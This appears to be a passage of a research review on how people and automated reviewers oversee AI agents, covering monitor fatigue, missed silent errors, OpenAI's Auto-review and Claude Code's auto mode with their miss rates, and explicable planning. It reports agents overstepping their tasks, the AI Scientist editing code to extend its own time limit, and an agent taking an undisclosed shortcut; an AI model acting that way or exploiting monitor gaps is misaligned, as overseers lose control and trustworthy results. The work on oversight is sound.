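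A rough calculation suggests that the move to automatic approval doesn't explain the rise in interruptions by itself. Suppose users interrupt a fixed share of turns when they approve each step and a higher fixed share when they don't, and experience only raises the share of sessions without approvals from 20% to 40%. If both kinds of session have about the same number of turns, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each step and 21% when they don't to produce the rise. So large a gap seems unlikely, which suggests that experienced users either interrupt more whichever way they work or give the agent harder tasks.

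Reviewers of finished code also change with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that someone must accept before they take effect. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the share they approved rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments they wrote on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human programmers' changes to the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. The agents' changes also stayed about the same size.

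Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most. But reviewers comment mainly when they object to something, so if the agents' code improved, an equally careful reviewer would approve more of it and comment less. The agents were updated during the study, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, approval again rose steadily, but the language of the reviews did not deteriorate as it might have if reviewers had stopped thinking. Earned trust therefore remains a serious possibility. To rule it out, researchers need to know which pieces of work contain mistakes, which is simplest if they insert the mistakes themselves.

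### Mistakes that pass the automatic checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people with at least basic skill in Python programming. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent got one task right, made a mistake in another that caused the automatic checks to fail with a comment explaining the problem, and made a "silent" mistake in the third that passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

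Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent mistakes. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a mistake as when they caught one, so a company couldn't find the bad approvals by asking its monitors how sure they were.

Participants did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but they often chose checks that could not reveal the mistake. In one task, the agent's code for calculating a customer's bill ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not expose this, and neither did asking the agent in general terms to check its work. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the mistake in 35 cases, but in five of those they looked at the evidence without seeing what it meant. Python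 beginners fixed 17% of the silent mistakes, while advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The study also tested whether people became more careful after a visible failure. Overall they did not: participants fixed 38.9% of the silent mistakes that came before the visible failure and 40% of those that came after it. Timing may have mattered, though, because participants fixed 12 of 24 silent mistakes (50%) that came directly after the visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between.

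Dissanayake and colleagues interpret this as a brief return of attention that one success is enough to undo, and they call the evidence suggestive. Only six people were in the group with a correct task in between, and if one of them had fixed both mistakes, the rate could have tripled. If the effect of a failure merely wore off, people should also have returned to about 39%, the rate before any visible failure, but they dropped far below it. Directly after a failure, the rate was about 11 percentage points higher than that 39%, a difference of two or three mistakes out of 24. The sequence with a correct task in between also always put the silent mistake last in its round, when participants may have been impatient to finish. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but an adjustment can't do much for a group of six. Even if the effect is real, a failure prompted it, and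 a harmless surprise may not do the same.

A larger change came between the rounds, after participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent mistakes they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. In the second round, their checks were better aimed and they understood the results better, though they did not check more often. This is encouraging for planted tests, which give the same kind of feedback. Practice may explain part of the gain, and nobody measured whether it lasted beyond the session.

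### Reading an agent's record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of how people check an agent's work from its record. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. All three studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and keeps a written log with screenshots.

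Participants in the first study used the existing display and missed small errors that had large effects. For example, they asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only half of the participants affected noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a record. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked each claim to a screenshot, and a checklist showed which task requirements the agent had met and what it had assumed. Participants recognised the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between the designs, so the ranking is tentative.

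People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, or that they would have done the same. One participant said that an approach different from their own was a reason to double-check. These monitors used surprise as the signal to check, much as the developer did with the deleted folder, so they missed errors when the agent approached the task as expected but got a detail wrong.

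For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record and compared it with the ordinary display.

| | Ordinary display | With checklist and links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence, out of 7, when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy is two more correct judgements out of 48, which is not a meaningful difference. The study is also too small to be sure of the time saved. The rise in confidence is worrying because a monitor who is sure of a wrong answer has no reason to look again. The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed to this confidence. They had written the checklists by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a check mark.

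Still, a faster check that is no less accurate is useful when attention is limited. A monitor could use the 40 seconds saved to examine something else, as long as her higher confidence doesn't lead her to skip checks she would have made before.

### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

Surprise also prompted people to act in an earlier study, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's web agent Operator doing eight others, on websites that contained dark patterns. These are designs that steer visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, such as an already ticked box for sharing personal data. Participants could pause the recordings, let them run to signal approval, or skip to signal disagreement.

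People avoided 10 of the 16 dark patterns more often when they oversaw the agent than when they did the tasks themselves. With the pre-ticked box, their avoidance rate rose from 33% to 80%. The rate stayed at 100% for four patterns and was lower for two. Yet people noticed dark patterns less often when overseeing the agent, reporting no awareness of one in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did themselves.

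Participants avoided traps they hadn't noticed by stopping the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Otherwise they mostly let it continue. Some looked only at the product the agent had chosen and never saw the manipulative claims attached to the others. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, often missing some of the actions, and 13 said they had to guess why it did what it did.

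The study counted avoided traps but not false alarms, and it did not penalise unfinished tasks, so a participant who skipped every recording would have had a perfect score. The improvement may therefore reflect a readiness to stop at anything odd more than any skill in spotting manipulation. Operator may also explain part of the improvement, because it asked for confirmation before sensitive steps and the researchers chose it for having avoided the most traps in their earlier tests.

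Each person oversaw only eight tasks, too few to show whether people would continue to stop the agent at everything odd after most of those stops had proved unnecessary. If they didn't, they would fall into the traps they had previously avoided without noticing.

### The rate of harmless surprises

None of these studies varied how often an agent does something odd but harmless. Anthropic's testers saw whatever ordinary prompts their sessions produced. Dissanayake and colleagues varied whether the agent's work was wrong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues varied how the record looked, and Tang and colleagues varied who did the task. No published experiment with people overseeing AI agents appears to have tested whether harmless surprises change how many dangerous actions monitors miss.

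The closest experiment varied how often an agent asked for confirmation. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired the agents' mistakes. In one condition they checked the work only at the end. In the other, the agent also stopped at intermediate points, chosen with a mathematical model to keep the total time short. The intermediate stops cut the time to complete a task by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. This shows that a few well-placed interruptions can save more time than they take. The experiment did not test whether people become less careful as they receive more requests.

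Turan varied the load on a simulated reviewer and found that, beyond a certain point, sending more actions for review can make an agent less safe. But Turan assumed fatigue in the simulation, so the result can't show that people tire in that way.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) also found the low-prevalence effect in a related task, image labelling, when it varied how common targets were. Combining several people's labels usually reduced errors, but it did not reduce misses when only 10% of images contained a target. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of those targets, so a majority vote tended to miss them too. A company that let three monitors decide on each risky command by majority vote could have the same problem, since 86% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command they saw.

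An experiment on harmless surprises could adapt Anthropic's method by varying how often the agent does odd but harmless things, say in 1% of its actions for some testers and 10% for others. Both groups would see the same dangerous command after the same number of prompts. The researchers would need to record refusals of harmless prompts and the time spent on each request to tell whether testers had raised their threshold for refusing or were reading carelessly.

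Suppose a study tested whether extra surprises reduced the share of people who noticed a dangerous command from 17% to 12%. With one such command per person, it would need about 775 people in each group, or roughly 1,550 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Planting several commands per person would reduce the number of people needed, but anyone who spotted the first would be watching for the next.

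## Deciding which actions reach a person

Companies that use agents can't wait for such an experiment, because they have to decide now which of an agent's actions a person should see. Each escalation uses some of a monitor's fixed amount of attention, so asking about everything doubtful can do harm, even though one more question seems harmless.

### A monitor who tires

Turan put this idea into a formula. Let r(n) be the chance that a monitor catches a harmful action if it is the nth action she reviews:

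r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

C is her capacity, the number of reviews she can do before she starts to tire. Up to that point she catches everything. Each review beyond C lowers her reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20% at 40 reviews past C.

Suppose her capacity is 25, and she has to review one harmful action placed at random among a number of harmless surprises. If there are 20 harmless surprises, the harmful action comes no later than her 21st review, so she always catches it. If there are 100, it is equally likely to be in any of 101 places. Her reliability adds up to 25 over the first 25 places, 23.6 over the next 40 and 7.2 over the last 36. Dividing the total of 55.8 by 101 gives her about a 55% chance of catching it. With 200 harmless surprises, her chance falls to 38%.

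The formula also shows how adding an action to the queue affects the monitor's later judgments. Suppose the company inserts one more action at the 25th place in a long queue. The monitor will judge that action perfectly, but 40 later actions move back a place, and the monitor's reliability on each falls by two points, or 80 points in total. If all errors are equally bad, adding the action is worthwhile only if it is at least 80% as likely to be harmful as those behind it. The threshold rule compares an action's risk with the harm done by a false alarm and by a miss. When the queue is full, the company also has to compare actions with each other.

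Turan ran the model on the 125 test actions and used the automated reviewer's risk scores to decide which ones went to the simulated monitor. A dangerous action could get through because its score was too low or because the monitor was too tired to catch it.

| Monitor's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if she reviews everything |
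|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity Turan tested, sending every action to the monitor was less safe than holding some back. This result follows from the assumption that the monitor tires, not from measurements of people, and a monitor with a capacity of 125 would do best by reviewing everything. The safest shares to send, 64% and 72%, also come from a test set full of dangerous actions, and the safest share would be far lower in ordinary use.

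Turan acknowledges that real monitors make mistakes even when fresh. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, which is below the model's minimum reliability. If most monitors start at that level, getting them to read the first request properly matters more than preventing fatigue later in the session.

The model also leaves out boredom and complacency. It treats a monitor who has had no escalations for a month as perfectly reliable when one arrives. The experiments on vigilance and complacency make this hard to believe. A more realistic curve would probably show lower reliability when escalations are very rare as well as when they are very frequent.

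### Earlier research on when to ask an expert

Turan credits the main ideas to research on "learning to defer", in which a program handles some cases itself and passes the rest to an expert. Most of this research assumes that the expert is equally good all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their system, FALCON, counts the cases the expert has already handled and considers both this count and the new case when choosing who should decide it.

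FALCON's simulated experts improve during a short warm-up and then decline along an S-shaped curve. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. During training, the program receives a reward for each correct answer and a penalty for using the expert more often or less often than a target rate. The researchers tested FALCON on four collections of images, including tissue samples from the colon and photographs that evoke emotions. It was more accurate than four earlier methods at every level of reliance on the expert.

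This shows that a program can plan around fatigue if people tire roughly as the curves assume. But unlike real experts, the simulated ones are as likely to get an easy image wrong as a hard one, and they recover only between sessions. A tired developer can probably still recognise a command that wipes a disk, but may miss a changed word in a database script.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, instead treated capacity as a fixed limit. They simulated nine fraud analysts, each of whom could take a limited number of cases. One model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge each case correctly. A second program then assigns the whole batch to minimise the expected cost of errors within these limits. Without the limits, the best plan might be to send every case to the best analyst, who could not review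 them all. The method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

Assigning a whole batch suits a team reviewing yesterday's alerts, because the team has all the cases before it starts. An agent waiting for approval needs an answer before anyone knows what other requests will come that day, which is closer to FALCON's problem. The fraud research also suggests sending different actions to different people, which isn't possible with a single tired monitor. For example, a company could send database changes to the person who runs the database, who would need less time than anyone else to judge them.

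### How many agents one person can supervise

A monitor can also run out of time long before she is tired, especially if she supervises several agents at once. Robot researchers have a simple way to calculate the limit. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined neglect time as how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again. The number of robots one person can keep going is called the fan-out:

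fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an agent works for 18 minutes between questions and each question takes two minutes to answer, one person can handle 10 agents, a number known as the fan-out. The other nine keep working while she answers one, but she is constantly busy. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, she could manage seven agents.

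The formula also assumes that she turns to each agent the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell added the time an agent spends waiting, because she is dealing with another one or hasn't noticed:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each question waits four minutes on average, the fan-out drops from 10 to 4. If one question in four concerns a harmless surprise that takes ten minutes to check, the average interaction time doubles to four minutes and the fan-out drops further, to about 3, even if the waits get no longer.

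To see how much waiting matters, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated aircraft. Including the waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%. Most of the waiting happened because the operator hadn't realised that an aircraft needed attention. The 36% reduction came from the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Many agents now work similarly, carrying on unless someone stops them. Each version had only three users, so the percentages are rough.

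Another version warned operators about busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, but its users became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. In *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024), novices supervising three or six simulated robots tended to fixate on explicit warnings when the display included them. Alerts therefore also affect how well people watch the things that have no alert.

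Fan-out measures whether the work keeps moving, not whether it is safe. By the original formula, a monitor who approved every request after five seconds could supervise 217 agents. Such quick approval is a practical danger for companies that judge their monitors by output. Among the failures of systems with many agents, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) include oversight that becomes saturated faster than people can intervene, in their report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*.

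### OpenAI's Auto-review

AI companies have responded by putting an automated reviewer between the agent and the person monitoring it. OpenAI released one for its coding agent Codex in April 2026, and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it.

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in a chosen area and run local commands. It has to ask before doing anything outside the sandbox, such as connecting to the internet. Under Auto-review, a second Codex agent answers these requests instead of the user. This reviewer considers what the user wanted, the security policy, the context and the likely effects of the action. If it refuses, it gives a reason, and the first agent looks for a safer way to continue. At OpenAI, the first agent finds an acceptable alternative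 more than half the time, but repeated refusals end the run.

OpenAI separated the two roles because training rewards the first agent for finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval rule as an obstacle. The second agent only has to decide whether the action should go ahead.

OpenAI gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions from its own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. An automated reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found another way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The proportions vary with the task and the sandbox settings.

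Without Auto-review, a developer whose agents take 300 actions a day would get about 22 approval requests daily. With it, she would get one roughly every 11 working days. She would be far less tired, but she would be answering an unfamiliar kind of question after two weeks without practice.

The sandbox removes 93% of the possible questions by limiting what an action can reach, without judging whether the action is odd. The folder deletion in the opening example would probably run inside the sandbox without a review, but downloading the packages again would need the internet, so it would go to the automated reviewer.

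### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's auto mode sorts actions into three groups. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately, and so do actions that fit a narrow rule the user has written. The agent can also edit files inside the project without a review, because the project's version history lets the user inspect and undo the changes. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each action.

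The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same information and makes the final decision. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. Another program checks web pages and other material the agent reads for instructions an attacker may have planted.

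When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would also start new sessions in auto mode.

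The classifier checks whether an action is authorised, not whether it is surprising. In the case of the cancelled job, the agent had guessed which job the user meant. Auto mode is designed to treat an action based on such a guess as unauthorised and block it, even if the command looks ordinary.

The classifier also misjudges authorisation. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions the classifier had allowed and found that in most cases it had identified the danger. But it had wrongly treated something the user said or approved earlier as permission for the action, much as the developer did with the database script.

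### How often the automated reviewers are wrong

Both companies tested their automated reviewers on harmless and dangerous actions.

| | Auto-review | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions stopped | Up to 0.9% of requests that users had approved | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
| Dangerous actions missed when an agent overstepped its task | 9.7% of artificial cases | 17% of 52 real cases |
| Other dangerous actions missed | 0.7% of artificial attacks through planted instructions | 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks |

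The columns don't show which product is better, because the companies used different tests. Auto-review's figure for harmless actions is also accurate only if users were right to approve those actions. Some users approved actions without reading them, so a few of Auto-review's refusals may have been justified.

Auto mode's 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, so the true rate for such actions could be from 9% to 30%. These were real cases of an agent overstepping, and they looked more like sensible work than the plainly dangerous commands in Anthropic's later experiment did. The classifier missed 11% of those dangerous commands, and unlike the human testers, it did no worse in long sessions.

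Anthropic chose to accept some of these misses. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions but missed only 6.6% of the real dangerous ones. Suppose 2 actions in 1,000 are harmful, as in the earlier examples. Over 10,000 actions, adding the second stage prevents about 800 needless blocks and lets through two more harmful actions. This is worthwhile unless a miss is nearly 400 times as bad as a needless block. Some misses could easily be that bad, since a needless block usually makes the agent try once more without affecting the user. A company might do better to use only the stricter first stage for actions that could destroy customer data.

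Adding a person after the classifier would have helped very little in Anthropic's experiment. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Commands that were hard for the classifier were apparently hard for people too, so the two checks together caught fewer dangerous commands than they would have if their mistakes were unrelated.

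Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each, and 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. But some users turn auto mode off for their riskiest jobs. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he checks every action himself when Claude is working on live infrastructure. Manual sessions would then include more serious accidents even if manual review were just as good as auto mode.

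The only direct comparison of the two products comes from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired. It made 720 attempts to hijack each agent through planted instructions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. With no automated reviewer, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for Codex. Because the Claude models almost never fell for these attacks even without a reviewer, the test shows little about what auto mode adds, but it does show that Auto-review stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a newer version shortly before Anthropic published the results.

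### What the developers say their systems cannot do

Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security. In some cases, OpenAI's testers could mislead it into approving an action, and the company doesn't expect systems of this kind ever to give firm guarantees. Auto-review also isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims. It reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, so OpenAI says other methods must cover that risk, including monitoring the model's reasoning.

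Anthropic says auto mode reduces risk but does not eliminate it, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. It says the 17% miss rate is a large improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who had been reading every request carefully.

In Vorwerck's article, engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, and at the healthcare company Garner Health similarly keep the final say over messages that Claude sends to other people. They decide what to review based on its consequences, whether or not it looks strange. Anthropic picked these customers to promote its product, so their satisfaction is weak evidence, but they have little reason to exaggerate how often they turn auto mode off.

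### The objection that people lose the ability to oversee

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that using AI agents gradually weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about the ironies of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when she has to step in. A developer who has stopped writing database scripts will eventually find it harder to spot errors in one.

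They also describe a loop that could make the problem worse. Developers often train AI systems on signs of user approval. If tired monitors approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour agents that write confident, simplified summaries, which make careful review less likely.

Passi and Singh are more concerned about lost understanding than about lost skill. They argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know what the agent can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. Products tend to provide pause buttons and approval prompts, which are easy to build, but not the knowledge people need to decide when to use them. An automated reviewer that hides most of the agent's work makes this problem worse.

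Both critiques concern human oversight in general, not these two products. Mitchell and colleagues even recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement. They want companies to combine these checks with breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice at the underlying work and human review of related actions in batches.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have replied directly, but both defend their designs by pointing to what users do without them. OpenAI found that frequent prompts lead people to switch off the sandbox, write rules that allow almost anything, or approve commands they don't understand. Anthropic tested auto mode against an average user clicking through prompts. On this view, the realistic alternative is a developer who approves 97% of requests, mostly without reading them, and so gets little practice at reviewing them.

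That is a good answer to anyone who wants the old prompts back, but it doesn't address the longer-term worry. A design can catch more dangerous commands this year and still leave fewer people able to judge such commands five years from now. Mitchell and colleagues consider whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Their evidence that skills decline comes largely from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and from people's own accounts. It is still unclear whether the skills of people who monitor agents decline and, if so, how quickly.

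The loss would matter most when the automated reviewer returns control to the user. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after repeated blocks, when something is most likely to be wrong. The user may not have followed the session for hours, and has to work out what the agent was trying to do, why the classifier blocked it, and whether the next request is a sensible alternative or another attempt at the same thing. Cummings and Mitchell list this reorientation among the delays in supervising several aircraft, but say they could not separate it from the rest of the time an operator spent on a problem.

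### What people miss when they no longer see minor oddities

Passi and Singh describe a laboratory where biologists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted error. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they checked the agent's steps. The agent had not destroyed or leaked anything, so an automated reviewer that looks for danger would have had no reason to stop it.

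They also mention the AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran too long, it tried to edit the code to extend its time limit instead of making the experiments faster. That may do no harm in a test, but someone who saw it would learn to put limits where the agent can't change them. Passi and Singh argue that people form a realistic idea of an agent's weaknesses by seeing partial failures like these.

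In OpenAI's snapshot, the user heard about three of the seven refused actions. In the other four cases, the agent found another way after the automated reviewer rejected its action as too risky, so the user could carry on without knowing. She can learn more about the agent from these attempts than from hundreds of routine commands. If she never looks at them, she also can't judge whether the automated reviewer is too strict or too lenient.

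Reviewing blocked actions afterwards would take the monitor little time. With auto mode's published error rates and 2 harmful actions in every 1,000, the classifier would block about 57 of 10,000 actions, 17 of them harmful. At 300 actions a day, that is fewer than two blocks a day, or about 17 minutes' work if each takes ten minutes to understand. Nearly 30% of the actions she reviewed would be harmful, compared with 0.2% of all the agent's actions. The experiments on rare targets suggest that people notice far more when harmful actions are that common. Because the classifier has already blocked these actions, none of them is waiting for her answer, and she can review them at a quiet moment.

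A list of blocked actions wouldn't reveal what the classifier wrongly allowed. Only about one in 2,900 of the allowed actions would be harmful. A monitor who read 60 of them a day, chosen at random, would come across a harmful one about every ten weeks, too rarely to measure the classifier's mistakes. Planted tests would measure them better. The list also wouldn't have shown the biologists that their agent had measured only one fly. To find that kind of shortcut, someone has to follow a few ordinary runs from start to finish, including runs that raised no alert and gave the right answer.

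## Keeping an agent's actions within what people expect

An automated reviewer can keep a harmless surprise from reaching a person, but it doesn't make the agent's behaviour any less odd. Developers can also build an agent that considers what people expect when it chooses how to do a task.

### Explicable planning

Robot researchers worked on this problem years before companies sold coding agents. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, imagine a robot that has to darken a room. It can close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. Breaking the bulbs may be the cheapest plan for a robot that can't easily move around, but the people in the room would much prefer either of the others. Their solution, explicable planning, is to have the robot choose the plan with the lowest value of

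cost of the plan + α × distance between the plan and the one a person would expect

The weight α sets how much worse a plan the robot should accept to behave as people expect. If α is zero, the robot ignores their expectations. If α is very large, it does what they expect almost regardless of how much worse the plan is.

The distance is hard to calculate because the expected plan exists only in someone's head. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate it from how people interpret what they see. An observer who knows the robot's goal watches a plan one action at a time and names the task that each action seems to serve. If she can't think of one, she leaves the label blank. The plan's explicability is then

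number of actions with a label / number of all actions

In one example, a rover has to put a box into storage and inspect two places. It drives to a box and loads it, which the observer labels "collect". She expects it to go to the storage area next, but it drives elsewhere, so she guesses that it is going to inspect something. When it immediately turns back, she can't explain why and leaves the label blank. A statistical model trained on many labelled plans predicts which labels people would give to a new one, and the robot can use it to score plans before carrying them out.

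The deleted folder from the opening example shows what the weight does. Suppose the agent can either delete the folder and download every package again, or search for the corrupt package and replace only that one. Each plan has four actions, and the developer can explain every action except the deletion. The table uses the share of unexplained actions as the distance and measures everything in minutes of the agent's time.

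| | Delete the folder | Replace one package |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 2 | 5 |
| Distance | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total if α = 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Total if α = 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Total if α = 20 | 7 | 5 |

The agent deletes the folder as long as α is below 12 and replaces the single package if α is higher.

Measuring distance by the share of actions that are unexplained has a flaw. If the agent read 16 harmless files before deleting the folder, only 1 action in 20 would be unexplained, and the distance would fall to 0.05. With α at 20, the agent would again choose the deletion unless the reading took more than two minutes. The deletion would startle the developer just as much. Counting the unexplained actions would avoid this problem, and Zhang and colleagues leave the choice of measure to whoever applies the method.

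### What the robot experiments found

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation, where a fixed rule stood in for human observers. The model's estimates of explicability were rough, mostly falling between 50% and 150% of the correct value. If observers would understand 60% of a plan, for example, the model could estimate anywhere from 30% to 90%. The estimates were still good enough to improve the rover's plans. In one set of trials, the easier-to-follow plans took between 0.4% and 12% more steps on average.

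They then showed 13 people videos of a real robot building towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift. The robot could identify these from markers, but all the blocks looked alike to the viewers. The plan that took the least effort sometimes looked roundabout because the robot was avoiding a heavy block. Viewers could explain 78% of the actions in the least-effort plans and 97% in the explicable ones, and they rated the plans 6.9 and 9.7 out of 10, respectively, for how understandable they were.

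The researchers chose eight problems in which the most efficient plan was likely to look odd, so the benefit in everyday work would be smaller. They also measured whether people understood the robot, not whether people had more attention left for other things or noticed more of its mistakes. The viewers were puzzled only because they lacked one fact, and painting the heavy blocks red might have prevented their surprise without making the robot lift anything extra.

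The robot's planner worked from a fixed list of actions with known costs, but a language-model agent can write almost any command. The simpler version of the method, which generates several plans of similar cost, scores them, and picks the most explicable, could still work for such an agent. A company could have its coding agent draft five plans and use a second model to choose the one that would look least strange to the monitor.

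That second model would need to learn from people's reactions, and approval records are poor evidence of what people expect. A developer who stops to investigate a request has probably found something she can't explain, but one who approves a request may have expected it or may not have read it. Users approve 97% of prompts, so a model trained on those approvals could end up predicting that people expect nearly everything.

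### Predictable actions and legible actions

An action can match what an observer expects and still leave her unsure what the agent is trying to do. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) call a movement predictable if it is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly.

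Experiments with people confirmed that moving the way an observer expects can conflict with making the robot's goal clear early. Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* describes a robot reaching for one of two objects. If the observer knows which object it is reaching for, she expects the direct route. But a direct reach can look much the same for either object at first. To show early on that it is reaching for the object on the right, the robot swings its arm further to the right than it needs to.

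The same conflict can arise with software. Suppose a developer checks on an agent and thinks it equally likely to be working on the test database or the live one. In either case, there is a 90% chance that the agent's first action is to open the settings file both databases share, so seeing it do this leaves the odds even. The agent could instead begin with a longer command that names the test database. Suppose it would do this 10% of the time when working on the test database and 1% of the time when working on the live one, perhaps to compare the two. Seeing this command would raise the developer's estimate that it is working on the test database from 50% to 91%. Opening the settings file is far more predictable to someone who already knows which database the agent is using, but the longer command is more legible.

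A developer who has just given an agent an instruction knows the goal, so she mostly benefits from predictability. If she supervises ten agents and one interrupts her with a question, she may have forgotten what it was doing, so legibility matters more. The familiar script in the opening example was predictable but hardly legible, because the database's name was one word in the middle of a long line.

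Agents can also confuse people by exaggerating their actions too much to signal a goal. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a robot's movement could stray from the expected path. Exaggerated movements within the limit helped novices recognise the robot's goal, but movements beyond it confused them and made them less confident that they knew its goal. Later comparisons are less clear, since plain, straight movements sometimes revealed the goal just as well, depending on how humanlike the robot was. A coding agent that took unusual steps only to signal its purpose would use up some of the attention those steps were meant to save.

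*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that when people worked alongside a robot, predictable and legible movements improved their joint performance and made people trust the robot more. More trust is not always an advantage for someone whose job is to catch mistakes. The people who checked an agent's record with a checklist also became more confident, including when they accepted a wrong answer.

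Researchers use these words differently. Zhang and colleagues use "predictability" to mean how easily an observer can guess which task comes next, and they compare it to Dragan's legibility. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives a related definition, in which an action makes a plan more predictable if it leaves fewer ways for the plan to continue. By that definition, a plan can be explicable without being predictable. For example, it is unsurprising for an agent to read a test file, but it could do many different things next.

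### Consistent behaviour

An agent doesn't have to act the way people would have expected beforehand, because they can learn what to expect if it always solves the same problem in the same way.

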